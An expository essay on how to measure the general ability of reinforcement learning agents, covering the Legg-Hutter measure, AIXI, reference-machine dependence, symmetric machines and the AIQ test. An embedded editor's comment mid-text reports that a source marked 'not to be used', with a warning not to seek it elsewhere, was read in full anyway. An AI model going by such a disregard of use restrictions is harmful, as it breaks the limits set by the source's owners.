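# Measuring how good a reinforcement learning agent is, and what "sufficiently powerful" would mean

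## Where the question comes from and what a measure of an agent is

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards and learns by trial and error to collect more of them. Such agents have learned to play Go, chess and Atari video games. It is easy to find out which of two agents is better at a single game by running both and comparing their scores. It is much less clear what it would mean for an agent to be good in general, and researchers have proposed formulas, tests and rankings to settle the question.

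An influential claim about artificial intelligence depends on what "sufficiently powerful" means. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) suggest that a "sufficiently powerful and general" agent of this kind could in the end produce intelligence and the abilities that go with it. In their conclusion they put this as a conjecture: if reinforcement learning agents are "sufficiently powerful" and learn to collect as much future reward as they can, intelligence could emerge from them in practice. If the conjecture is true, they add, it offers a direct path to artificial general intelligence.

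The paper's main hypothesis is that intelligence, with all its abilities, can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. A squirrel that wants to stay fed has to recognise good nuts, remember where it hid them and bluff other animals about the hiding places, so this one goal requires perception, memory and social intelligence. The hypothesis could be true even if nobody ever built such an agent. The conjecture goes further and says that agents that learn from experience to maximise reward will in practice develop sophisticated intelligence when placed in a complex environment. Silver and colleagues do not guarantee how quickly the abilities would appear, and they grant that one can construct artificial environments in which learning fails. As practical evidence they point to game-playing and robotic agents, but they admit that these face far narrower environments than animals do.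 An older "reward hypothesis", which Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, trace to Richard Sutton and Michael Littman, concerns only whether rewards can express every goal.

In a 2021 reply, Samuel Allen Alexander objected that the paper offers no measure of how good an agent is, and that without one it is hard to know what "sufficiently powerful" means. He wanted to use such a measure in an environment that rewards agents for designing good agents. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2022) makes a different objection, that a single number is not enough to serve as a reward.

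Alexander's complaint seems fair. Silver and colleagues define a good agent as one that does well at maximising cumulative reward in its environment. But this definition covers only one environment at a time, and an agent that is superb at Go may be useless at everything else. The conjecture also risks being empty. If "sufficiently powerful" just means "powerful enough for intelligence to emerge", the conjecture cannot be false, because any agent that failed to become intelligent would not count as powerful enough. A measure of power that does not depend on whether intelligence emerges would avoid this problem. There are other ways to make "sufficiently powerful" precise, some of which need no score, but a measure is the obvious place to start.

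### The interaction loop

An environment sends an agent an observation and a reward, the agent chooses an action, and the cycle repeats. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) illustrates this with a guessing game. In each round, two coins are tossed, and before they settle the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will show. A correct guess earns a reward of 1 and a wrong guess earns 0. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the system that tosses the coins and gives the rewards is the environment.

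More precisely, an *agent* is a rule that uses the whole history of observations, rewards and actions to choose an action or assign a probability to each action. "Always guess 1" is an agent, and so is "count the heads and change the guess if the coins look biased". An *environment* is a rule that returns an observation and a numerical reward after each action, possibly with some randomness.

These definitions leave out computing time, so two programs that always choose the same actions are the same agent, even if one needs a second per move and the other a century. Silver and colleagues have a more physical agent in mind. It has limited memory, and its environment keeps changing while it computes. For example, a lion goes on attacking while the agent is still deciding whether to run.

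The *expected total reward*, V, is the average sum of rewards an agent collects in a given environment. Two fair coins show exactly one head half the time and two heads a quarter of the time, so over ten rounds "always guess 1" has a V of 5 and "always guess 2" has a V of 2.5.

Most environments have no natural last round, so the total reward may be infinite. When the reward arrives also matters. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per cycle with one that spends 80 cycles exploring, at an average of 0.2, and earns 1.0 per cycle from then on. After 100 cycles the fast learner leads about 90 to 36. The slow learner catches up around cycle 640 and by cycle 1,000 is ahead, 936 to 900. Which one is better depends on how much we care about the near future.

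The usual remedy is to discount rewards, multiplying a reward *i* steps ahead by γ^*i*, where γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 ten steps away counts for about 0.42. But someone then has to choose γ, which determines how far ahead an agent should look. Legg and Hutter instead allow only environments whose rewards are never negative and never add up to more than 1, so V lies between 0 and 1 without discounting.

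This only moves the choice. Suppose the coin game pays 1/2 for a correct guess in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third, and so on. "Always guess 1" then has a V of 0.5, as it should, but the first ten rounds contain 99.9% of the available reward, so a slow learner has no chance to do well.

### The learning algorithm and the policy it leaves behind

People use the word "agent" both for a *learning algorithm*, which keeps changing its behaviour in response to rewards, and for a *trained policy*, the fixed behaviour that remains when training stops. Both fit the definition above because they turn histories into actions, but they are different agents and can deserve different scores.

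Suppose a learning algorithm is trained to guess how many of two coins will land heads, and each coin lands heads 90% of the time. Both land heads in 81% of rounds, so training ends with the policy "always guess 2". On those coins, the frozen policy beats a fresh copy of the algorithm, which has to lose some rounds before it learns the bias. If fair coins replace them, the frozen policy stays right only a quarter of the time, while the algorithm adapts and is eventually right about half the time.

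Experimenters have had to decide which of the two to score. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), a paper on a popular collection of Atari games, describes several conventions. Some researchers train for a fixed period and then test the final policy with learning switched off. Others test the best policy found during training, which hides how unstable the learning was. The best training score is also biased upwards because it is partly luck, so a fair estimate needs a second, independent test. A third convention uses the area under the learning curve, which reflects the whole learning process but does not distinguish steady progress from erratic performance with the same average.

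According to *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), performance often drops during training, usually by a moderate amount but by more in complex environments, so the last policy can be considerably worse than the best one the algorithm visited. Two laboratories could therefore run the same algorithm and report different scores because one kept the last policy and the other kept the best.

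The conjecture is about the learning algorithm, so even an accurate score for the finished policy may measure the wrong thing. Silver and colleagues base their argument on an agent that can "continually adjust its behaviour", which a frozen policy cannot do. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, call it a dogma of the field that learning means finding the solution to a task, when it could mean adaptation.

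### Agent measures and program length

An *agent measure* is a function that takes an agent and returns one number meant to express how good the agent is. A *comparator* only picks the better of two agents, without giving either a number.

Expected total reward, V, depends on the environment as well as the agent. Combining an agent's values of V across environments into one number therefore requires deciding how much each environment counts. A plain average is possible with three environments, but Legg and Hutter point out that infinitely many environments cannot all have equal weight. They propose giving simpler environments more weight, which requires a definition of "simple".

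They use *Kolmogorov complexity*, written K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it. A long string of random coin flips almost always has high complexity because, with no pattern to exploit, the program has to contain nearly the whole string. An environment is a rule, so it too has a shortest program and a complexity.

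Program length depends on the programming language. The *reference machine* is the universal computer, in effect the language, relative to which we count. Changing it does limited damage. If a program of length *c* lets the new machine imitate the old one, then

K_new(x) ≤ K_old(x) + c

for every object x, with the same *c* throughout. For very complex objects a fixed surcharge hardly matters. For simple ones it can matter a lot: if two environments have complexities of 10 and 15 bits on one machine, and *c* is 100, nothing in the inequality stops a different machine from reversing their order.

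### What "accurate" could demand

It seems reasonable to demand at least four things of an accurate agent measure, and it is not obvious that any one measure can meet all of these demands.

A measure of agents should at least give better agents higher scores. It is uncontroversial that one agent should not score lower than another if it collects at least as much reward in every environment and more in some. But in most pairs of interesting agents, each does better than the other in some environments, so it is in dispute which should score higher.

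A stronger requirement is that distances between scores mean something. A day at 90°F seems twice as warm as a day at 45°F, but in Celsius the temperatures are 32.2 and 7.2 degrees, a ratio of about four and a half. The encyclopedia article *Measurement and Measurement Theory* explains that statements whose truth depends on the choice of scale are of little use in science. The same problem arises with agent scores. Squaring every score between 0 and 1 keeps the agents in the same order, but an agent that scored twice as high as another now scores four times as high. A ranking alone therefore can't show that progress is speeding up or that one agent is far ahead.

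"Sufficiently powerful" needs less, because if we square every score and the cut-off, the same agents still pass. But it does need a cut-off, and no measure supplies one by itself. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) prefers measures to yes-or-no definitions of intelligence because any threshold would be arbitrary. Even a perfect measure of agents would therefore answer only half of Alexander's question, since somebody would still have to choose the cut-off and justify it.

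A measure should also be computable, meaning that a procedure can take an agent and return its score in a finite time. No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every object, so a measure built on it has the same problem. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes Legg and Hutter's measure as a theoretical definition, unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

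Legg and Hutter reply that a definition is not a test, and they use randomness as a comparison. If we defined a random sequence as one that passes some fixed list of statistical tests, a person could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passed them all. They think it is better to define the ideal cleanly and accept that tests only approximate it.

That is a good reason to tolerate an incomputable definition, but it is little help to someone with two actual agents to compare.

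Finally, the score should not depend on arbitrary choices. If agent A beats agent B only because the measure's designer preferred one programming language to another, the result reflects that preference. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the relative intelligence of two agents can change with the reference machine. They expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines, but they do not prove it, and they say that nobody has yet found an elegant solution. Short lists of environments have the same problem more obviously, because somebody chose the list. The last two demands also conflict. A short list makes the score easy to compute but is hard to defend, and although including every computable environment is easier to defend, the score then becomes impossible to compute.

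### Three agents in three environments

The table illustrates the disagreements with an invented example. It gives the expected total reward V of three agents in three environments, on the scale from 0 to 1.

| | E1 | E2 | E3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Agent B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Agent C | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

These numbers are exact, and all three agents faced the same environments. A is the best agent in E1, B in E2 and C in E3, so in any pair, each agent beats the other somewhere. The uncontroversial rule that an agent is at least as good as another if it does at least as well in every environment therefore does not rank any two of these agents, and it remains open which of the three is best.

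<!-- Notes for the editor. (1) Please delete the stray words "I find..." at the end of the paragraph on randomness, under 'What "accurate" could demand'. (2) S7 (Alexander's reply) is neither used nor marked: the researcher's note reports that its record page was refused as "not to be used", with a warning not to seek it elsewhere, and that the full text was read after that. What the section tells of Alexander comes from your outline alone. If the paper is cleared for use, its details and markers can be added. -->

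## The Legg-Hutter measure: reward averaged over all computable environments

The best-known agent measure covers every environment that a computer could simulate. Legg and Hutter collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and summarized them in an informal one: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula expresses each part of this definition mathematically. Most disputes about the measure concern the weight it gives each environment.

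### From the phrase to the formula

We can tell a person the goal, but not a dog or most programs. Legg and Hutter therefore use rewards, as an animal trainer uses treats. The environment determines what earns a reward, such as winning a game or solving a puzzle, so they measure an agent's "ability to achieve goals" in one environment by V, its expected total reward.

Legg and Hutter limit the "wide range of environments" to computable ones, meaning those whose probabilities a program can calculate. They would like to include every possible environment, but most have no finite description, so no computer could run a test in them, and they contain little structure for an agent to learn. Outcomes in a computable environment may still be random. Nobody can predict a series of fair coin flips, but a very short program can give the probability of heads as 1/2 each time. Legg and Hutter argue that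 all known laws of physics are computable, and that an agent that can handle computable environments would probably cope even if the universe turned out not to be computable.

The limit of 1 on the total reward narrows the class of environments further but makes discounting unnecessary. With a discount factor of 0.95, an agent looks only about 20 steps ahead, and for any fixed horizon there is a task that needs a longer one. Looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. Critics find the bound unrealistic because nothing about the universe requires rewards to be limited. Legg and Hutter answer that a reward is an interpretation of what happens, like the pain of touching something hot, and not something the universe supplies. The bound applies to the goal system that does the interpreting, which they include in the environment only for convenience.

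The weights come from Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. If an intelligence test asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10, although the polynomial 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits the four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth. Legg and Hutter want agents that prefer the simple pattern to do well on average, so they give simple environments more weight. They accept that such an agent will sometimes fail. In one of their examples, a questioner points to one $10 note after another and hands it over whenever the player answers "yes". By the thirteenth note, "yes" is clearly the intelligent answer, but the questioner shoots anyone who gives it in that round, so a player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might survive.

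Each additional bit doubles the number of possible programs, so Legg and Hutter halve the weight for each bit. An environment μ of complexity K(μ) gets the weight 2^(−K(μ)), and the score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ whose total reward never exceeds 1.

The score always lies between 0 and 1. No program that the reference machine accepts is the beginning of another. If we write a program by flipping a coin for each bit, a particular program of *n* bits comes up with probability 2^(−*n*), and the same flips can never produce two different programs. The weights therefore add up to at most 1, and no V exceeds 1. We can also read Υ as the average reward the agent collects when we draw an environment at random, with probability 2^(−K), without telling the agent which one it is.

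The appeal to Occam's razor has critics. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, points out that the razor is a reason to prefer short answers, whereas the programs in this measure are questions. Longer programs are harder questions, so they arguably deserve more weight. He concedes that infinitely many weights with a finite sum must eventually shrink towards zero. Legg and Hutter argue that a complex environment need not be difficult, since it could give the full reward whatever the agent does. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to the razor. The weight does seem to be the part of the formula with the least support, since a finite sum doesn't require the weights to halve with every extra bit of program length.

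### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

An agent can achieve the highest possible score on this measure. Before each action, it calculates the probability of every environment from that environment's weight and everything that has happened so far. It then considers all possible futures and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Hutter had already defined this agent and named it AIXI. AIXI is mathematically well defined, but no program can implement it because the program would have to compute K, which is uncomputable.

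AIXI gets the highest score because it maximises the average that Υ measures. Legg and Hutter derived Υ from an older ranking of agents, which Hutter had designed to reflect AIXI's equations, so AIXI's first place isn't independent evidence that the measure is right.

A proof that AIXI does well by some other standard would be better evidence. Legg and Hutter cite several, including a theorem that AIXI converges to optimal performance in any class of environments where a general agent can do so. But *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) points out that the theorem doesn't apply to the class of all computable environments, because no agent can do so in all of them. The paper also shows that on some reference machines AIXI gets stuck even in a bandit problem, where an agent only has to find out which of several slot machines pays best.

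### The case for the measure

Legg and Hutter judge their measure by properties that a good test of intelligence should have. They consider it valid because it formalises a mainstream definition step by step. They also think it is general, because a broader measure would need a well-defined task that no computer could run. Such a task would conflict with the Church-Turing thesis, the view that Turing machines can carry out every effective procedure. Υ doesn't depend on how other agents perform, unlike an IQ score, which places a person relative to other people. It also doesn't presuppose human senses, language or culture, whereas the designer of an IQ test has to decide how many puzzles should be verbal and how many visual.

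They also argue that the measure ranks simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random should score low because it exploits no pattern. A somewhat better agent keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and what reward came next, and usually picks the action with the best record. This agent fails in an environment that rewards an action only if it differs from the previous one. An agent whose table covers the last two steps finds that pattern, but it does badly on a playground slide where resting at the bottom gives a small reward, climbing gives none and sliding down gives 16 times as much as resting. An agent that adds up the next two expected rewards will climb. Each of these agents should score higher than the one before. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, should score below even the agent with the simplest table, because chess has a small weight and Deep Blue fails in every other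 environment.

Legg and Hutter do not care how an agent works inside, as long as it succeeds in a huge range of environments. This is their reply to the philosophical objection that a gigantic table of stored answers could score well without any real intelligence. They also give no credit for efficiency. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we would not call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain is smaller.

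These arguments make the measure attractive, but its ordering of the simple agents is less certain than it seems. Legg and Hutter claim only that the better agents earn more reward "in general", and how much the exceptions matter depends on how the environments are weighted.

### Two machines, two rankings

In the table of agents A, B and C, each agent beats each of the others in some environment. Leike and Hutter prove that the same holds for any two deterministic agents that act differently after some history both can reach. We can construct a computable environment that produces this history and then gives a reward of 1 for ever if the agent takes the first agent's action, and 0 for ever otherwise. We can construct another that favours the second agent. So neither agent does at least as well as the other in every computable environment, and ranking them depends on the weights given to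 the environments.

Suppose that on some reference machine the shortest programs for E1, E2 and E3 have 2, 4 and 5 bits. The weights are then 1/4, 1/16 and 1/32, and the three environments contribute

0.9/4 + 0.1/16 + 0.3/32 ≈ 0.241

to the score of agent A. On another machine the lengths might be 5, 4 and 2. The table gives the sums for all three agents.

| Program lengths of E1, E2, E3 | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
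|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 5 | 0.241 | 0.200 | 0.138 |
| 5, 4, 2 | 0.109 | 0.113 | 0.291 |

A has dropped from first to last, although the agents and their rewards are the same. The two machines differ by at most 3 bits on each of these environments.

These partial sums cover three environments, whose weights add up to about 0.34. The other environments can have a combined weight of up to 0.66, so including them could still change the order on either machine.

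The inequality K_new(x) ≤ K_old(x) + *c* means that changing machines lengthens an environment's shortest program by at most *c* bits. Its weight therefore shrinks by at most a factor of 2^*c*, and an agent's score on the new machine is at least its old score divided by 2^*c*. For *c* = 10, an agent that scored 0.5 on the old machine is guaranteed only about 0.0005 on the new one.

### How far the choice of machine can go

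Hibbard proved that a single environment can determine almost the whole score. For any choice of environment and any small number ε, he constructs a machine on which the one-bit program "1" produces the chosen environment, giving it weight 1/2. Every other program must start with a long string of zeros. With enough zeros, all other environments together weigh less than ε, so every agent's score lies between V/2 and V/2 + ε, where V is its reward in the chosen environment.

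If we apply this to E2 and put ten zeros in front of every other program, the remaining environments together weigh less than 0.001. Agent B then scores about 0.35, C about 0.25 and A about 0.05, so each of the three agents comes first on some machine. The machine is still universal, because it can run every program with only ten extra bits. Hibbard concluded that the measure needs a constraint on reference machines to be unbiased.

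Leike and Hutter went further. They work with discounted rewards and a slightly larger class of environments, and they allow any weighting that a universal machine can produce. For every margin ε > 0, however small, they prove the following:

- For any computable agent, there is a machine on which this agent scores within ε of the highest score that any agent reaches there.
- For AIXI built on one machine, there is another machine on which this same AIXI scores at most ε, while the best agent scores at least 1 − ε.
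- If we keep the measure fixed and build AIXI on a different machine, the resulting agent can score within ε of the lowest possible score.

It follows that on some machine, an agent that does nothing gets nearly the highest intelligence score that any agent can get on that machine. The theorem doesn't imply that this score is close to 1.

AIXI can fail when it is scored under different weights from the ones it was built with. Suppose an environment gives reward 0 forever after AIXI's usual first action and reward 1 forever after any other, and this environment has weight 1 − ε. AIXI still chooses its first action using its original weights, so it takes the usual one and misses nearly all the available reward.

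Leike and Hutter make an arbitrary computable agent π score well by using what they call a dogmatic prior. They define an environment that behaves like the ordinary mixture of all environments as long as the agent acts as π would, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. This environment gets weight 1/2, and the ordinary mixture gets only ε/2. If ε is 0.01, an agent that considers deviating has to assume that the threat is about 100 times as likely to be real as not, so it expects a reward of less than 0.01 from deviating. It will act like π as long as it expects more than that from doing so. An agent that never deviates can't learn whether the threat is real, because the two environments look the same to it. The best agent for these weights therefore behaves almost exactly like π, so π scores almost as well as the best agent.

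*Realism about the external world* (2026) explains that researchers who study program length usually treat the choice of machine as insignificant, because their theorems hold on every machine. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) fixes one machine as the reference. This is reasonable for prediction, where a predictor sees the right answer whatever it guessed, so changing the machine adds at most a constant number of wrong predictions. But an agent sees only the consequences of what it does. If its initial weights keep it from trying an action, it may never learn that the action was safe.

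None of this proves that two sensible machines would rate the agents we care about differently. Leike and Hutter call their own machines unnatural, but it is hard to say what a natural machine is. Markus Müller proposed weighting each machine by how easily the others can imitate it, but the calculation has no stable solution. Another proposal is to require short translation programs, in both directions, between a candidate and some trusted machine. Leike and Hutter object that we would then have to choose the trusted machine. Their own figures also suggest that the requirement is too weak. For ε = 0.001, the dogmatic machine can imitate the ordinary one with about 10 extra bits, and the number of extra bits in the other direction depends mainly on the complexity of the favoured agent. "Do nothing" is about as simple as an agent can be, so the machine that favours it would probably pass. *Hierarchical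 Solomonoff Induction* (2026) offers a partial answer, that a class of machines with desirable properties for induction cannot be one that assigns arbitrary weights. This excludes some candidates but doesn't single out a machine.

### Why equal weights are no way out

Avoiding the problem by weighting environments equally, instead of favouring simple ones, can give every agent the same score. Hibbard shows this using a version of the No Free Lunch theorem, which states that all optimisation algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all finite problems. He considers environments that have a finite number of internal states and never return to a state they have left, and he gives equal weight to all environments with the same number of states. Every agent's score is then the average of the possible rewards, which is 0.5 if the rewards are 0 and 1.

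For every environment that gives a reward of 1 for a certain action in a certain state, there is another that gives 0 for it and is otherwise identical. The agent is in that state only once, and it cannot tell from anything it saw earlier which of the two environments it is in. Learning therefore does not help, and a brilliant agent does no better on average than one that acts at random.

Some critics have used the No Free Lunch theorem to argue that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem assumes equal weights, which they don't use. This reply seems right, and Hibbard's result supports it by showing that a useful measure has to favour environments where the past is a guide to the future. Environments with short programs tend to be like this. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, similarly argue for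 a universal bias that would let an algorithm succeed in all interesting domains. But a general case for favouring simplicity doesn't determine which machine should define it.

Hibbard proposes writing the environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical operations, and setting a lower and an upper limit on program length. The lower limit prevents a few tiny programs from dominating the score. The upper limit leaves a finite number of environments, so complex ones can get more weight than simple ones. He admits that numerical operations bias the measure towards environments that resemble the physical world, but considers this an advantage. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) replaces the infinite sum with a finite list of tasks, each with its own weight. Both proposals are more practical than the original, but they require someone to choose the language or the list, which Legg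 and Hutter had hoped to avoid.

### Symmetric machines

Leike and Hutter asked what other properties a good reference machine should have. In *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, Alexander and Hutter (2021) propose symmetry between reward and punishment. They allow negative rewards, with the total in each environment between −1 and 1. Every environment then has a dual, which gives a reward of −*r* wherever the original gives *r*. Every agent also has a dual, which reacts to a reward of *r* as the original reacts to −*r*. If an agent is good at finding rewards, its dual is equally good at finding punishments. The dual agent's total reward in the dual environment is the negative of the original agent's total in the original environment.

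A reference machine is *symmetric* if every computable environment has the same complexity as its mirror image. Given a suitable encoding of histories, we can make any machine symmetric by requiring every program to begin with one of two keywords, POS or NEG. POS leaves the rest of the program unchanged, and NEG reverses all its rewards. Each keyword takes one bit, so the shortest programs for an environment and its mirror image have the same length.

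On a symmetric machine, the score of an agent's dual is the negative of the agent's own score. An agent that always presses the same button is its own dual, because reversing the signs of its rewards would not change what it does. Its score therefore equals its own negative, so it must be 0. If the agent earns 0.4 in one environment, it loses 0.4 in that environment's mirror image, and the two cancel because they have equal weight. Alexander and Hutter state the result for agents that ignore rewards altogether, but the same proof covers agents that react to the size of a reward and ignore its sign.

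This is an improvement because the agent that does nothing gets 0 on every symmetric machine, so it can no longer earn a positive score through a convenient choice of machine. The drawback is that agents that seem clearly unequal can tie at 0.

A strongly negative score might also indicate ability, just as getting every question wrong on a true-or-false test indicates that someone knows the answers. Alexander and Hutter therefore regard the absolute value of Υ as an equally valid measure. It measures how well an agent can push rewards to an extreme in either direction, while Υ itself measures performance.

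Much of the arbitrariness remains, because symmetry fixes the weight of an environment relative to its mirror image but not relative to any other environment. If we convert the two machines in the example to symmetric ones, the programs for E1, E2 and E3 each get one bit longer, assuming that the mirror images had no shorter programs. If the duals of A, B and C also collect nothing in these environments, the mirror images contribute nothing, all six partial sums halve, and the ranking still reverses.

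We can convert Hibbard's rigged machine in the same way. The favoured environment and its mirror image then together dominate the score, and an agent does well if it collects much more reward than its dual in the favoured environment. Further symmetries could narrow the choice of machine. For example, Alexander and Hutter point out that we can modify a machine so that renaming the actions doesn't change an environment's complexity.

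They suggest that the dependence on the machine may even be useful, because there are many kinds of intelligence. To measure chess intelligence, one could choose a machine on which chess-related environments have the shortest programs. This is sensible for studying chess players, but less helpful for Silver and colleagues' conjecture, because an agent might count as "sufficiently powerful" on one machine and weak on another.

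### How little complex environments count

Even if everyone agreed on a machine, the score would depend mostly on simple environments. Because V is between 0 and 1, an environment of complexity K contributes at most 2^(−K). An agent that goes from complete failure to perfect performance in this environment raises its score by exactly that amount. (If rewards can be negative and V runs from −1 to 1, the limit is twice as high.)

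Mastering a 20-bit environment adds less than one millionth to the score. In an ordinary programming language, a program that plays chess against the agent and enforces the rules would probably need more than 1,000 bits. Learning to beat it would then add less than 10^(−300). An agent that earns 0.01 more reward in a 5-bit environment gains about 0.0003, which is more than it could gain by mastering a 12-bit environment.

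So if we know an agent's score only to within 0.001, we learn nothing about its performance in any particular environment of 10 bits or more. This limits how much the measure can help with the conjecture, which is about agents in complex environments. As Legg and Hutter point out, an agent with a very high score must do well in most simple environments and reasonably well in many complex ones. But the score doesn't show which complex ones, and the real world might not be among them.

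Complex environments can weigh far more together than any one of them alone. But Hibbard points out that on any machine, a finite number of environments determines all but an arbitrarily small part of the score. Two agents that do equally well in those environments can differ completely in all the others and still have almost the same score. He adds that a few lucky early actions in simple environments can give a less intelligent agent a lead that a better agent can't make up in difficult ones.

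Discounting has a similar effect. Leike and Hutter describe an agent that copies AIXI's behaviour for the first *k* steps from a stored table and then repeats one action for ever. Because discounting makes late rewards nearly worthless, this agent scores as close to AIXI as we like if *k* is large enough. The agent is computable because its table is finite, although nobody could write out the table in practice, since AIXI is incomputable.

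If "sufficiently powerful" means scoring above some cut-off below the maximum, then some agent that eventually stops reacting to anything will qualify, however close to the maximum the cut-off is. Legg and Hutter could repeat that only performance matters, but nearly all of the performance that counts towards the score falls within a limited period, and an agent of the kind that Silver and colleagues describe has to keep adjusting its behaviour.

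### Why no program can compute the score

The main obstacle to computing the measure is that no program can compute K, the length of the shortest program that prints a given object. Suppose a program could compute K for every object. We could then use it to write another program that goes through all objects in order and prints the first one whose K exceeds a billion bits. This second program would be far shorter than a billion bits, yet it would print an object that no program that short can print, which is a contradiction.

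We can run more and more programs for longer and longer and note the shortest one found so far that produces a given object. Its length is an upper limit on K, but we never know when to stop, because a shorter program that is still running might produce the same object later. Telling whether a running program will ever finish is known as the halting problem, and no general method solves it.

Even a table of all the complexities would not be enough to compute the score, because the sum has infinitely many terms and the decisive reward in any one environment may come arbitrarily late. Legg and Hutter suggest estimating the score from a sample of environments and replacing K with a computable complexity measure that also counts running time.

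Alexander and Hutter show that on some symmetric machines, it is impossible to compute even whether an agent's score is positive or negative. They describe an environment that first gives a reward of 0.01 and then waits for the agent to enter the code of a program. If the agent does so, it loses 0.51, and the environment runs the program and gives a reward of 1 if the program ever finishes. The agent ends up with 0.5 if the program finishes and −0.5 if it doesn't. On a machine where this environment and its mirror image outweigh all the others, anyone who could compute the sign of every agent's score could solve the halting problem. The sign is easy to compute on some machines that aren't symmetric, such as one that gives most of the weight to an environment where every agent gets a reward of 1, which makes all scores positive. Alexander and Hutter leave open whether the sign is computable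 on any symmetric machine.

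## Computable versions: the AIQ test and the anytime intelligence test

The Legg-Hutter score can't be computed, but a program can estimate something close to it. Around 2010, researchers proposed two tests based on its formula. For the AIQ test, Shane Legg and Joel Veness kept as much of the formula as they could and replaced its infinite sum with a random sample. José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe changed more for the anytime intelligence test, because they wanted a single test for people, animals and machines of any speed.

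### Random programs as environments

In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness call their score the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. They generate programs at random, bit by bit, so simple environments turn up more often without anyone having to calculate their weights. We can draw N programs, run the agent once in each, and take a plain average:

AIQ(π) ≈ (1/N) Σ V̂(π, p_i),

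where p_1 to p_N are the sampled programs and V̂ is the reward the agent actually collected.

Sampling avoids Kolmogorov complexity. An earlier test, the C-test, needed a complexity value for each task, and finding that value for a single 15-symbol program meant running more than 2 trillion programs. The drawback of sampling is that we know the length of one program for an environment but not the length of the shortest. The weights also differ slightly from Legg and Hutter's, because every program that produces an environment adds to that environment's weight.

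Suppose again that E1, E2 and E3 have programs of 2, 4 and 5 bits, and no other programs exist. The sampler then draws the three environments in the ratio 8 : 2 : 1. In a large sample, agent A averages about 0.70, B 0.58 and C 0.40, the same order as before. A small sample can be misleading. If the first three draws are E1, E2 and E2, B leads with 0.67 and A comes last with 0.37.

Legg and Veness write their environments in BF, a programming language with eight symbols. A BF program moves a pointer along a tape of cells, raises or lowers the number in a cell, reads input, writes output and repeats loops. Every BF program is syntactically valid, so programs are easy to sample. In each cycle, the program receives the agent's latest action, followed by its earlier ones. The first symbol the program writes is the reward, on a scale from −100 to 100, and the next is the observation. For example,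 if the input and output symbols are the numbers 0 to 4, the program ",.." reads the agent's action and writes it twice. Action 4 then gives a reward of 100, action 0 gives −100, and the agent observes its own last action.

Legg and Veness added an instruction that writes a random symbol, so that environments can involve chance. They also added a bit at the start of each program that determines whether to flip the sign of all its rewards. Any agent that ignores its rewards, such as one that acts at random, therefore has an AIQ of zero, for the reason Alexander and Hutter later gave for their symmetric machines.

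To get around the halting problem, the test discards any program that needs more than 1,000 computation steps in a cycle. About 90% of programs stay within this limit. The test also discards programs that lack either a read or a write instruction.

Legg and Veness also had to drop Legg and Hutter's limit on the total reward, because nobody can tell whether a random program will stay within it. They instead use trials of a fixed length in which every cycle counts equally. They chose this over discounting because discounting gives the least weight to late cycles, when the agent has learned the most. A trial includes the time the agent needs to learn, so AIQ measures a learning algorithm, not the policy it ends up with.

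The sampling error shrinks slowly as the number of programs grows, so the AIQ test uses several statistical methods to reduce it faster. When comparing two agents, it runs both on the same programs so that neither gets an easier sample. It also groups programs by features such as length, samples more from the groups where results vary most, and weights the average to correct for the uneven sampling. The grouping alone made the test about four times as efficient.

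### The first results

Legg and Veness tested six kinds of agent:

- Random chooses every action at random.
- Freq records the average reward for each action and usually picks the best one, ignoring its observations.
- Q(0) is the basic form of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a table of how much future reward to expect from each action in each situation.
- Q(λ) also passes credit for a reward back to earlier actions.
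- HLQ(λ) is similar but adjusts its own learning rate.
- MC-AIXI is a computable approximation of AIXI, and by far the slowest of the six to run.

They sampled 10,000 programs for each test, except for MC-AIXI, and plotted the scores with approximate 95% confidence intervals. In trials of 100,000 cycles, the agents ranked in the order listed, as Legg and Veness had expected, with Random at zero and MC-AIXI at the top. All scores were lower in shorter trials, and MC-AIXI was no longer first because it learns slowly. As with Legg and Hutter's slow and fast learners, the ranking depended on trial length.

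They also varied the power of MC-AIXI. Its score rose steadily as it simulated more possible futures before each action. Letting it consider more of the past seemed to stop helping at a depth of eight, but the error bars were too wide to be sure.

These results show that the test can distinguish agents that differ in an obvious way. The results are weaker evidence that the test measures intelligence, as Legg and Veness acknowledge, because the expected order was itself a judgment about the algorithms. Legg and Veness also searched for the settings that gave each agent its best score, so the agents were partly tuned to the test.

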